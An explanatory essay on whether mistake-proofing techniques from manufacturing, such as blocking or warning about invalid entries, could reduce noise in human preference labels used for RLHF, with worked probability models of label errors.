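# Mistake-proofing (poka-yoke) for human preference labelling: does blocking invalid choices reduce noise in RLHF feedback?

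## Mistake-proofing in factories and preference labels in AI training

Poka-yoke (pronounced POH-kah YOH-kay), or mistake-proofing, is the practice of designing a step in a job so that an error cannot happen, or so that the person who makes it notices at once. Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer who taught and consulted at Toyota, turned it into a system in the 1960s. Manufacturers use it to rely less on inspectors who pick out bad products at the end of the line.

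Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements. A rater reads two answers that an AI system has written to the same request and records which one is better, and this record is called a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to train the system to give the kind of answer people prefer.

Some preference labels are wrong, which adds noise to the training. A factory engineer would probably look at the labelling screen before blaming the rater, and ask whether it could refuse entries that make no sense and whether that would improve the labels. Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of this on an RLHF screen, so an answer has to draw on theory, related experiments and results from other fields that have tried it.

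### Shingo's switch

The best-known case in Shingo's writing involves a switch with two push buttons, each of which needed a spring under it. Workers sometimes forgot a spring, and customers complained. Grout and Downs describe the change in *A Brief Tutorial*. The worker first counts two springs out of the bin into a small dish, then assembles the switch and checks the dish. If a spring is still there, one button is missing its spring, and the worker can fix it before the switch leaves the bench.

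Shingo's point was that the worker does not have to become more careful. Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo* (2024) quotes his 1986 book *Zero Quality Control*, in which he wrote that supervisors who tell workers to pay more attention are asking them to work "as if they possessed divine infallibility". He distinguished errors, which are things a worker does, such as forgetting a spring, from defects, which result if nobody catches the error in time. He thought errors were inevitable but defects could be avoided.

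The name reflects the same view of people. Shingo first used the word *baka-yoke*, "foolproofing". Around 1963, Arakawa Auto Body installed a device that kept workers from spot-welding seat parts on backwards. A department head told a part-time employee that it was a foolproofing device, needed because people sometimes mixed up left-hand and right-hand parts. She burst into tears, asked whether she had really been such a fool, and stayed home the next day. When Shingo heard about this, he changed *baka* (fool) to *poka*, an inadvertent mistake that anyone can make. *Mistake-Proofing Mistakes* (Hamilton, 2020) gives a different account, in which Shingo scolded managers at Panasonic. The Arakawa version is probably more reliable because it comes from Shingo's own book.

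In the blog post *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, the manufacturing consultant Baudin (2014) objects that the dish is not a good example because it adds a handling step and neither physically prevents the mistake nor detects it the moment it happens. He says a new operator in a hurry will skip the step. He prefers devices such as printer slots shaped so that a cartridge of the wrong colour will not fit. I think he is right that the dish is a weak safeguard, but that his definition is too strict, since Shingo himself counted immediate detection as poka-yoke.

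### Blocking, warning and inspection

A forgetful worker can still send on a switch with one spring, because the dish only gives a warning. A device at General Motors, which Grout and Downs also describe, stops the machine instead. The machine welds nuts to a sheet-metal panel and feeds them in from below, out of the operator's sight. When the feed jammed, the machine still ran its cycle, and sometimes nobody noticed the missing nut until the car was welded together and a bolt had nothing to screw into. Engineers drilled a hole through the welding electrode and ran an insulated wire through it, so that the wire touches only the nut. Now the machine completes its cycle only when a nut is in place to let current flow.

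Blocking stops the process until the fault is gone, whereas a warning signals the fault but lets the person carry on. On a labelling screen, disabling the Submit button until the rater has picked a response is a block. A message that the rater chose A but scored B higher is a warning if the rater can still submit.

Engineers generally prefer blocking errors to warning about them. Grout ranks the options in *Chapter 1. What Is Mistake-Proofing?*, the opening of his 2007 guide for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Devices that force the correct action come first, followed by devices that shut the process down, then warnings, then fainter sensory cues. The stronger devices require less attention and leave less to the user's discretion. Grout also favors undo buttons, because an error that takes two keystrokes to reverse is often nearly as harmless as one that never happened.

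However, blocks can also interrupt work unnecessarily. The Lean Enterprise Institute describes an assembly station where operators had to reach across a conveyor into deep containers. They often dropped a part or had to shake a tangled one loose, and each time the mistake-proofing device stopped the line. This happened several times an hour, and every stop meant calling a supervisor and filling in a record. Most of this fumbling would have done no harm. Baudin (2013), in *Yet Another Post About Poka-Yoke*, argues that operators under pressure will stop using any device that adds labour. A rater working against the clock has much the same reason to click through a pop-up without reading it.

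Shingo also cared about when a check happens. In a judgment inspection, someone sorts finished products into good and bad. A source inspection happens before the operation and checks for conditions that would cause a defect, as the wire in the electrode does. Informative inspection falls between the two. People use the defects they find to correct the process, and a worker glancing at the dish is doing a fast version of this. Shingo saw little value in sorting alone because it leaves the cause in place. Hamilton calls a device that traps bad parts "just a scrap sorter" if nobody then investigates them.

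*Attributes of Mistake-Proofing*, a later part of Grout's guide, reports that the manufacturer TRW cut its defects from 288 per million parts to 2, and that DE-STA-CO cut omitted parts from 800 per million to 10. The median device among the 112 in Shingo's book cost about $100. The defect figures are before-and-after counts with no comparison plant, and firms whose devices disappointed had little reason to publish. Even so, one would expect the method to work well on errors like forgotten parts. Grout stresses that the designer has to understand what causes the error, and that no device can block an event nobody anticipated.

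### From a click to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect preference labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. RLHF is now one stage among several in training a modern system, and it deals mostly with qualities such as style that are hard to write down as rules.

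Suppose someone asks a language model for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, an example from Lambert's *Lecture 8*. The model writes two poems, and a rater sees them side by side as A and B, with a scale underneath. On a common five-point scale, 1 means A is much better, 3 is a tie, and 5 means B is much better. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one poem. Say the rater slightly prefers A and clicks 3 on the eight-point scale.

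The software stores a row of data containing the request, poem A under "chosen", and poem B under "rejected". The rater's 3 has the same effect as a 1, because Anthropic's researchers, like others, reduced the grades to a binary signal before training the reward model. As Lambert points out, "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, so both poems may be dreadful.

The reward model takes a request and a response and produces a number, the reward score. To connect scores with clicks, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model. In words, the probability that a rater prefers A is the exponential of A's score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of both scores. Writing a and b for the two scores:

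P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(a) gives the second, which depends only on the reward gap, a − b. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. Scores of 10 and 9 give the same 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. This basic version does not allow for ties.

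In training, developers know the clicks but not the scores, so they use the formula to find the scores that make the recorded clicks most probable, which is the standard approach in Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. Each row widens or narrows the gap between its two responses' scores, with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If A scores 1 higher than B, a row that favours A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a row that favours B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. A single surprising label therefore has more effect on the scores than a single expected one.

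Not every surprising label is an error. At a gap of 1, the formula predicts that 27 raters in 100 will pick B, and all 27 may actually prefer it. A rater who prefers poem B and a rater who prefers A but presses the wrong button produce identical rows in the dataset.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Human raters don't need to review each answer. The reward model is only a proxy for human preference, so a fault in the labels can become a fault in what the system is optimised for.

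When a customer returns a dead switch, the factory can trace the fault to a missing spring, but a bad row of preference data rarely comes back to anyone. Buyers do check the data they receive. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with the early weeks used for calibration, and says buyers should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Discarding rows is judgment inspection in Shingo's sense. It becomes informative inspection if the buyer also works out what went wrong and changes the instructions or the labelling interface. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" because researchers have not closely studied how small changes affect the people using it.

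### Slips, misjudgements and noise

Whether a better labelling screen would help depends on how the label went wrong. The psychologist Donald Norman distinguished slips, which are errors in carrying out an intention, from mistakes, which are errors in forming one. Everyday English uses "mistake" for both, so "misjudgement" is a clearer word for the second kind.

A rater who prefers poem A but clicks B has made a slip. Slips also happen in other kinds of labelling. The instructions for *MultiMUC* (2024), a project in which workers corrected texts in several languages, mention people who pressed "submit" when they meant to press "save", and ask workers to try to avoid it. Poka-yoke is meant to make such reminders unnecessary. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) describes another slip, in which an annotator scrolls back through earlier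 work and accidentally changes a label. The tool in that paper prevents annotators from selecting labels that the project's rules exclude. Neither project collected preference labels, so these examples don't show how often RLHF raters make slips.

A rater who makes a misjudgement still clicks the response they meant to choose. Suppose two responses explain a tax rule, and the rater, who does not know the rule, picks the wrong one because it sounds more confident. A confirmation box asking "Are you sure you prefer A?" would not catch the error, because the rater does prefer A.

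Grout argues that a factory device can block a wrong action only if its designer knows the right intention beforehand, so mistake-proofing works better on slips than on misjudgements. He suggests in a footnote that Shingo's translator might have called the practice "slip-proofing" if he had read Norman.

When thousands of labels go into the same reward model, random and systematic noise have different effects. Random noise, such as tired raters occasionally hitting the wrong button, favours neither response on average. It blurs the preference, but more labels help to recover it. Systematic noise favours some feature of the responses. If raters tend to pick the longer answer whether or not the extra text is useful, collecting more labels from them only strengthens the reward model's bias towards length. Lambert lists several such biases, including those towards certain formatting, flattery,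 and responses that open well.

Slips often cause random noise and misjudgements often cause systematic noise, but there are exceptions. If a screen starts with response A already selected, every forgotten click counts as a vote for A, so these slips have a systematic effect. A rater who understands neither response and guesses has misjudged at random. An engineer could quickly fix the first problem by starting with nothing selected. A better button would not help the rater who guesses, who may need an expert's help or a way to say "I can't tell".

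### What a correct label would look like

*Shigeo Shingo*, a textbook chapter on his work, suggests that his approach may not work well outside manufacturing, because a system can automatically check the form of a message but cannot guarantee that people understand its meaning. Preference labels have much the same limitation. Software can check that the rater picked one response, or that two entries on the same screen agree, but it cannot verify from the click that the chosen poem is the better one.

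Some tasks, such as many mathematics problems, have answers that a machine can verify, so developers can mark the correct response as chosen without asking a rater. This leaves human raters with more of the tasks that have no reliable test, and rules about valid choices are hardest to write for those tasks. For example, a rater who wants to record a tie between two poems may be avoiding the effort of reading closely, or may have read both twice and found them equally good. If the labelling screen blocks ties, the rater has to pick a winner in either case.

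Shingo knew in advance that a good switch has two springs, so he could check for a missing one. AI developers have no such specification for a good answer, which is why they ask people to compare answers. A labelling interface can check that an entry is valid, but it has no standard for checking the judgement behind it, so it is unclear how much of the noise it can remove.

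## Which invalid labels an interface can block

A labelling interface cannot detect which response is better, so it can block only labels that would be wrong no matter which response is better. For example, it can reject a form that names both A and B as the single winner.

An interface can safely block an entry if no careful rater could ever intend it. Otherwise, it should only warn the rater. For example, a rater might score A below B on accuracy, clarity and tone, then pick A as the better response overall. The scores or the choice may be a mistake, but the rater may also have preferred A for a reason that the criteria leave out, so the interface should warn rather than block.

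Blocking also removes evidence the developer could later use to judge a rater. Someone checking the data can spot a rater who leaves one form in ten blank, but only if the screen accepts blank forms. When it refuses them, the same rater clicks something to get past the screen, and the resulting row looks like all the others.

| Fault | Device | Block or warn | Honest answer a block could refuse | Sign of trouble the device can hide |
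|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed entry: no winner, two winners, a score off the scale | Buttons that allow one choice; Submit stays off until the rater chooses | Block | "Equally good" or "I can't tell", if the screen has no button for it | Blank forms from a rater who is stuck or skipping work |
| Conflicting fields: A wins overall but scores lower on every criterion | A message that puts the two entries side by side | Warn | A preference that rests on something outside the criteria | Scores filled in at random |
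| Cyclic ranking: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | A message that lists the three choices, or a drag-and-drop list | Warn | Close calls, or different reasons for different pairs | Random clicking |
| Submission before both responses have appeared | Submit stays off until the rater has opened both | Block, but with no minimum time | A quick verdict when one response is plainly in the wrong language | Attempts to answer without reading |
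| Side or scale mix-up | The choice restated in words; an undo button | Warn | Any choice at all, since a mix-up looks like a preference | Frequent reversals, unless the software logs them |
| Faulty item: identical, empty or truncated responses | An automatic check before the rater sees the pair; a "faulty item" button | Block identical and empty responses; flag the rest | A real preference between two similar responses | Raters who pick a clear winner between identical texts |

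### Malformed entries and faulty items

Malformed entries are the easiest to block. Buttons that allow only one selection prevent a rater from choosing two winners, and a seven-button scale prevents a score of 9. But what counts as malformed depends on how the designer defines a preference. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) describes a screen with two sliders for each response, one for support and one for opposition. The two can't total more than 100%, and the screen counts the remainder as hesitation, so a rater who sets support at 80% and opposition at 10% is 10% hesitant. A rater who strongly admires a response's argument and strongly objects to its tone has to lower one slider to stay within the limit, and the data will then show a milder opinion than the rater holds.

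An entry with no winner is similarly ambiguous. If the scale has a tie button, the rater has not finished the form. If it has no tie button, the rater may have found the responses equal, and blocking empty forms makes them pick a winner anyway, which is called a forced choice.

A required field cannot stop annotators from skipping a judgement if the screen has already filled it in. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators to check whether AI answers to reasoning problems were correct. For the main set of problems, the screen showed four answers that a language model had already marked as correct or incorrect, and annotators changed any mark they disagreed with. An annotator who pressed Next without reading would have submitted a complete record that matched the model's marks. For the harder set of problems, the screen did not show these marks.

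The same screen had an "invalid" button for rejecting problems that did not belong in the benchmark and a separate "skip" button for problems annotators could not judge with confidence. One annotator's "invalid" was enough to remove an item. Having separate buttons helps because somebody has to fix or discard a broken item, whereas a difficult one may only need a different annotator.

Ideally, faulty items would never reach a rater, which is source inspection in Shingo's sense. Software can compare two responses character by character and drop the pair if they match. Near matches are harder to filter. Lambert reproduces a comparison that ChatGPT gave him, in which the two completions were very close in content. A filter that removed all such pairs would also remove two programs that differ by one character, even if that character decides whether the program runs. Truncation makes a pair faulty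 only if the labelling software cut the text off. If the AI system itself stopped in mid-sentence, a user would see the same thing, so the rater should be able to mark the response down.

Filtering out identical pairs also removes a test of the rater, since anyone who calls A "much better" than an identical B was probably not reading, and it can hide a fault in the system that generates the responses. At General Motors, an engineer could work out how often the feed jammed by counting how often the welding machine stopped. A filter for identical responses should likewise count the pairs it removes.

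It is hard to say how much bad data these simple checks would prevent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI assistants should use what they remember about a person, started with 972 preference judgements. The researchers removed 151 (16%) because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Software could have caught the incomplete pairs before anyone judged them, but the paper does not report how many of the 151 were removed for that reason.

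### Scores that contradict the choice

Fields can conflict when a form asks for both detailed judgments and an overall one. In *ReportLogic* (2026), annotators compared two research reports dimension by dimension and then gave an overall preference. Raters for OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) scored each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked them, so they could rank a response they had scored 3 above one they had scored 6.

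*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason not to block such combinations. Annotators first scored each answer from a search assistant on minimum standards, such as factual grounding, safety and format. They then compared the answers side by side, and the researchers used this overall preference to capture other qualities, such as usefulness and concision. An answer can score slightly lower on every minimum standard and still be the one people would rather read. If the interface blocked that combination, the overall preference would add nothing whenever the scores all favoured the same answer, because software could work it out from the scores.

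A block also leaves the rater to decide which entry to change, and the quickest fix may be the wrong one. A rater who really prefers A might raise A's accuracy score just enough to pass the check, which makes the fields consistent but the score false.

A warning could instead display both entries and ask the rater for a brief explanation. If many raters give the same reason, such as that the winning answer was funnier, the developer can add that criterion to the form. That would make the warning a kind of informative inspection.

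### Reading both responses and choosing the right side

An interface can reasonably block a verdict until both responses have appeared, because a rater cannot compare two responses after opening only one. Hui and Berberich (2021) did this in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, where paid online workers compared web pages for relevance to a search. The button that revealed the answer options stayed inactive until the worker had gone through both pages. The script could check only the order of clicks, so a worker could still open a page without reading it.

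Adding a minimum reading time would do more harm to the record than the simple gate, because speed is one of the better signs of carelessness. In *Crowdsourcing Multimedia QoE Evaluation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues had people compare versions of the same song or video that differed in quality. They marked a session as suspect if its choices on the most obviously different pairs contradicted the consensus. By the last few rounds, people in the suspect sessions were deciding in about 2 to 3 seconds, while others took 5 to 10. With a ten-second countdown, both groups would have taken at least ten seconds. Careless participants would have waited it out, and the researchers would have lost most of the difference.

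How raters read the responses also matters. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded the order in which raters read parts of a comparison. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two responses at least twice, which the researchers interpret as indecision. An interface that only requires both responses to be opened would accept labels from all of these raters, and from anyone who scrolled straight to the bottom.

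A rater can still press the wrong button after reading. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), people compared designs for app screens by pressing a number key. The 1 key meant A was much better, 2 that A was better, 3 that B was better, and 4 that B was much better. Someone who thought 4 was the highest score and pressed it to favour A would have recorded the strongest possible vote for B. Accidentally pressing 3 instead of 2 would also have changed the winner.

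Software has no reason to reject either entry, since both are valid. It can restate the choice in words, for example "You chose B as much better than A", and offer an undo button. Asking only "Are you sure?" doesn't show raters what they entered. The same project used a stronger check in a follow-up, where people saw their earlier choice, explained it in at least two or three sentences, and could change it. Someone who sees that they chose B but starts writing that A has the clearer layout will probably notice the mistake. Writing explanations takes time, though, and some people revise because they have changed their minds. A developer who wants to count slips should keep both the original and revised choices.

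### Rankings that go round in circles

Raters often compare more than two responses to the same request. Suppose a rater compares every pair of four poems, A, B, C and D. There are six pairs, each with two possible outcomes, so the rater can produce 2⁶ = 64 patterns of choices. Only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 of these fit a ranking from best to worst. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

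Someone who clicks at random is equally likely to produce any of the 64 patterns, so the chance of a cycle is 40 in 64, or 62.5%. It rises quickly with the number of responses:

| Responses | Pairs | Possible patterns | Consistent rankings | Chance of a cycle from random clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 88% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 98% |

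Someone who clicks at random through three sets of four poems has only a 5% chance of avoiding a cycle. Checking for cycles doesn't require knowing which poem is best.

Statisticians have long used cycles to judge the judges. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply a measure from Kendall and Babington Smith to language models that rank people for emergency care and housing support. It starts by counting the cyclic triples, meaning sets of three items whose choices form a cycle. In any consistent triple, exactly one item beats the other two. An item with s wins beats both of the others in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up gives the number of consistent triples, and subtracting that from all the triples leaves the cyclic ones:

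cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of s(s − 1)/2

Four poems form four triples. If two poems win two comparisons each and the other two win one each, 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 triples are consistent and the other two are cyclic, which is the most that four poems can have. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by this maximum, so here it is 0. A consistent ranking scores 1, and random clicking on four poems averages 0.5.

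Wu, Chen and colleagues used a similar measure to screen participants. Each session of their MP3 experiment had 15 comparisons between six versions of a song, and they rejected a session if fewer than 75% of the relevant triples were consistent. They excluded 128 of the 262 MP3 sessions this way. Across their experiments, the threshold caught 97% of the suspect sessions and wrongly flagged 14% of the others. But the researchers had no direct knowledge of who was cheating, so they labelled sessions as suspect using disagreement with the consensus and very fast final answers. The 97% therefore measures how well the consistency check agrees with those two signs, rather than how well it detects cheating.

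### Why a cycle should bring a warning

Careful raters also produce cycles. Suppose poem A has a reward score of 2, B has 1 and C has 0, and a rater's choices vary as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and C beats A 12% of the time. The chance of all three is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The cycle in the other direction has the same chance, so this rater produces a cycle in about 13% of triples. A random clicker produces one in 25% of triples, only about twice as often, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two apart.

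A rater may also have sound reasons for a cycle. They might prefer poem A to B because it is funnier, B to C because it scans better, and C to A because it sticks to the topic better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to clean preference data for reward models, notes that human preferences are often intransitive, meaning they contain such cycles. Its pipeline checks for cycles and near ties after collection, then corrects them or gives them less weight.

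Ties make the problem worse. Hui and Berberich compared workers who had to pick the better of two web pages with workers who could also call them equivalent. Triples were consistent 96% of the time when workers had to pick, but 75% when they could record a tie, and only 32% when the triple contained at least two ties. The researchers merged the answers of at least three workers for each pair, so some of the inconsistency reflects disagreement between people. But honest answers from a single worker can also explain much of it. A worker may see no difference between pages A and B or between B and C, yet see one between A and C because the two small differences add up. An interface that required perfect consistency would block these answers.

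Under the strict definition, letting raters record ties also makes more inconsistency possible. According to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), ties raise the maximum number of inconsistent triples among four items from two to four, which is every possible triple.

Blocking cycles also doesn't reliably repair a slip. A careful rater who would rank four poems A, B, C, D might click the wrong side in one of the six pairwise comparisons. If the slip is between neighbours in the ranking (A and B, B and C, or C and D), the choices still form a consistent ranking, so the check misses it. Only the other three possible slips create a cycle, so the check catches half of them, though these are between poems further apart in quality.

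Suppose the slip was to choose C over A. The interface rejects the form because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Reversing any one of these choices makes the form valid, but only reversing the last restores the true ranking. Reversing either of the others leaves two wrong pairs. A rater who reads the poems again will probably fix the right choice. A rater who reverses one at random to get to the next task will end up with 1.33 wrong pairs on average, compared with one before the block, so the block adds noise. A warning that lists all three choices and lets the rater keep them avoids pressuring raters into a false correction.

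### A clean record from random clicking

A drag-and-drop list prevents cycles completely, because the rater puts the responses in order and the software works out the pairs from their positions. This probably fits the factory idea of poka-yoke, since the rater has no way to enter the error. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) used such a list with volunteers.

A rater who places four poems at random in this interface produces one of 24 rankings, all of which are consistent, so the coefficient of consistency is always 1. On average, three of the six pairs are still wrong, as they were when the rater clicked through the pairs separately. The constraint leaves all of the noise in place and removes the inconsistencies that could have revealed the rater's carelessness.

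Pokharel and colleagues make the same point in general terms. A method that shuffles the candidates at random and reports every comparison according to that order never contradicts itself, but it gives a different ranking on each run. They recommend measuring agreement between runs as well as consistency within one. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) had suggested checking an annotator's stability through consistency instead of repeat ratings. That could work for separate pairs, but a drag-and-drop list makes every annotator's answers consistent, so the developer needs repeat ratings or questions with known answers.

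Other blocks need not lose so much information, because the software can log what it refuses. If a rater presses an inactive Submit button twenty times in an hour, the developer can look into it. A drag-and-drop list has no refused cycles to log, because raters cannot attempt one, but the software can still log how long the rater took and whether they moved anything. If the list starts in a default order, a rater can submit it untouched and produce a valid ranking without doing any work. It is better to start with an empty ranking and have the rater place each response in it than to require at least one move, which would be unfair to raters who agree with the starting order.

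Ranking is faster for careful raters and gives them fewer chances to slip. In the OpenAI project, raters ranked between four and nine responses to a request, and the researchers trained the reward model on every pair. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and ranking nine items is much quicker than making 36 separate choices. But each slip can reverse more pairs. Putting the best of nine responses last reverses eight pairs, whereas a wrong click on a single pair reverses one. The misplaced response also creates no cycle that would reveal the mistake. A ranked list therefore makes most sense where the developer already trusts the raters or has another way to check them.

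### Valid labels that are still wrong

A rater who always picks the longer response can fill in every field, open both texts and never contradict an earlier choice, because lengths always form a consistent order. This rater's coefficient of consistency is 1, the highest possible score. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. An interface cannot block every vote for the longer response, since that response is sometimes better. Kilcher and colleagues told their volunteers to read every reply and not to rank by length, but had no device to enforce these instructions.

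An input rule also can't remove disagreement between raters, which may not be an error. Suppose three people rank three poems as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. When Kilcher and colleagues merged their volunteers' rankings, they added the strongest majority preferences first and skipped any that would have completed a cycle. This gives a usable ranking, but readers can't tell from the final order that people disagreed.

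Other raters have no settled opinion to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations are non-attitudes or opinions made up on the spot, especially on questions of value. The most inconsistent annotators in existing data had entered valid answers on the form, but when the researchers removed these annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

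Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). In the other 24, they switched to the other response or moved to or from a tie. Both answers were valid each time, so a labelling interface would have had no reason to block either one.

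## What models of label noise predict

A labelling screen can prevent some wrong clicks. Nobody has measured how much of the noise in RLHF data comes from wrong clicks, but simple probability models can estimate the benefit of preventing them. On plausible numbers, it is about the same as collecting a tenth more labels. In similar models, the loss from blocking ties can be larger than that gain, and blocking ties can also bias the reward model.

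### What a wrong click costs

Suppose a share p of raters prefer response A to response B, and a share s of clicks land on the wrong side at random. The votes for A come from raters who prefer A and click correctly, plus raters who prefer B and slip:

observed share for A = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

If 73% of raters prefer response A to response B and 10% of clicks select the wrong response, A gets about 68% of the votes. When a share s of clicks is wrong, the errors multiply A's distance from an even split by 1 − 2s, which is 0.8 here. A keeps its majority as long as fewer than half the clicks are wrong. But unless the training method allows for flipped votes, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.78 between A and B, when the true gap is 1.

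Flips also make each label less informative, so the developer needs more labels to estimate the gap equally well. When raters are evenly split on a pair, a flip rate of s leaves each label with only (1 − 2s)² of its information. This is because flips reduce the signal to 1 − 2s of its original size but leave the random scatter in the votes unchanged, and the number of labels needed grows with the square of the scatter-to-signal ratio.

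The loss is greater for lopsided pairs. At a reward gap of 3, about 4.7% of raters prefer B. If 2% of clicks are wrong, B's share rises to 6.6%, and more than a quarter of B's votes are accidents. For any pair, the full factor is (1 − 2s)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)), where q is the observed share for A.

| Clicks flipped | Information left, evenly split pair | Information left, gap of 3 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 |
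|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 68% | 0.95 |
| 5% | 81% | 44% | 0.89 |
| 10% | 64% | 24% | 0.78 |
| 17% | 44% | 12% | 0.63 |

Guessing has the same effect as slipping. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater who judges some pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. A coin flip is wrong half the time, so a rater who guesses on 4% of pairs produces the same data as one who slips on 2%. The paper reports that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets, but that figure doesn't show how much of the noise comes from slips.

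### What 72% agreement implies

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, one of the early RLHF projects on language, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to compare summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Two labellers who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time.

Assume that each pair has a right answer and that each labeller gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the other. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

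(1 − e)² + e² = 0.72

This gives e = 0.168, or about one wrong label in six.

These assumptions can be checked against the project's own data. Single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, which implies an error rate of 16.8% if labellers and researchers erred equally often. At that rate, the majority vote of three labellers would be wrong 7.5% of the time and would agree with a researcher on 78% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%. If all the disagreement had come from pairs on which everyone guessed at random, voting would have left agreement at 72%.

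The check can't show that the minority was mistaken, because the numbers would look the same if 17% of people had different taste in summaries on each pair. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, against 65% to 80% otherwise, which is some evidence that many disagreements were resolvable. Discussion may have helped them notice things they had missed, or they may have just given way to one another. By the same formula, 95% agreement implies an error rate of 2.6% per label. If the researchers entered their labels after talking, that rate would include any misclicks, so it is a rough upper limit on how often careful people click the wrong button.

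### What removing the slips would gain

If 2% of the labels in the summary project were slips and a perfect device prevented them all, the error rate would fall from 16.8% to 15.5% and agreement between labellers would rise from 72% to 73.9%. The error rate would fall by less than two points because some slips cancel misjudgements. A labeller who wrongly prefers B but accidentally clicks A records the right answer.

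Catching every slip is worth about 8.5% more labels (1/0.96²) for evenly split pairs, and about 16% more for pairs on which 85% of raters would choose the same response. Catching only half the slips would be worth about 4% more labels for the evenly split pairs.

These gains limit how much work the device can add. If a comparison takes a minute, a confirmation step that takes more than five to ten seconds loses more labels than it saves. Losing even poor labels matters, because on an evenly split pair a label with a 30% chance of being flipped still carries 16% of the information in a clean one. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that the reward model did better with low-confidence labels than without them.

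More recent agreement figures don't change the picture much. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators judged AI-generated videos. When comparing two videos, they agreed 54.7% of the time. Their Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.35. Together these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 30% agreement. That requires at least four answer options, so the two-option formula doesn't apply to the 54.7%, which isn't directly comparable with the 72%.

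Kappa can be roughly converted to agreement by assuming that the two answers are equally common. On that assumption, 72% agreement is a kappa of 0.44, and a kappa of 0.35 is 67.5% agreement, with an error rate of about 20%. Eliminating a 2% slip rate would raise that agreement to 69%. The gain on evenly split pairs is still equivalent to 8.5% more labels, because it depends only on the slip rate.

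The same annotators reached a kappa of 0.49 when they judged each video alone as a pass or a fail on a specific quality. Eliminating a 2% slip rate from the comparisons would have raised kappa only from 0.35 to 0.38. The tasks differ, so the contrast is loose, but it suggests that a clearer question can improve agreement more than an interface that prevents slips.

### How large a test would have to be

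An improvement of this size is hard to detect. Suppose a developer gives half the raters the new screen and scores everyone against known answers. Accuracy should rise from 83.2% to 84.5%. The developer needs about 11,000 labels in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. Without known answers, the developer can compare agreement rates instead, which takes about 8,800 pairs per group, each labelled twice, or roughly 17,600 labels per group.

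Both estimates are probably too low for a real trial. They assume independent labels, but labels from the same rater resemble each other, so a trial that assigns each rater to one screen needs more labels. If the device catches only half the slips, the effect is half as large and the trial needs about four times as many labels.

It would be cheaper to count slips directly by logging how often raters reverse a choice after the screen restates it. At a true slip rate of 2%, a thousand labels would produce about 20 reversals, enough to put the rate between roughly 1% and 3%. The count would miss slips that raters overlook and include some changes of mind, but it would show whether a large trial is worth running.

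Checking raters one at a time also takes many labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully attentive rater from one who guesses on some pairs. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, the expert would need 100 to 500 labels per rater, even under the optimistic assumption that the expert knew the true share of people who prefer each response. These datasets contain many pairs on which people split almost evenly, so an honest vote is hard to distinguish from a random one. A 2% slip rate is equivalent to guessing on only 4% of pairs, which would be even harder to detect.

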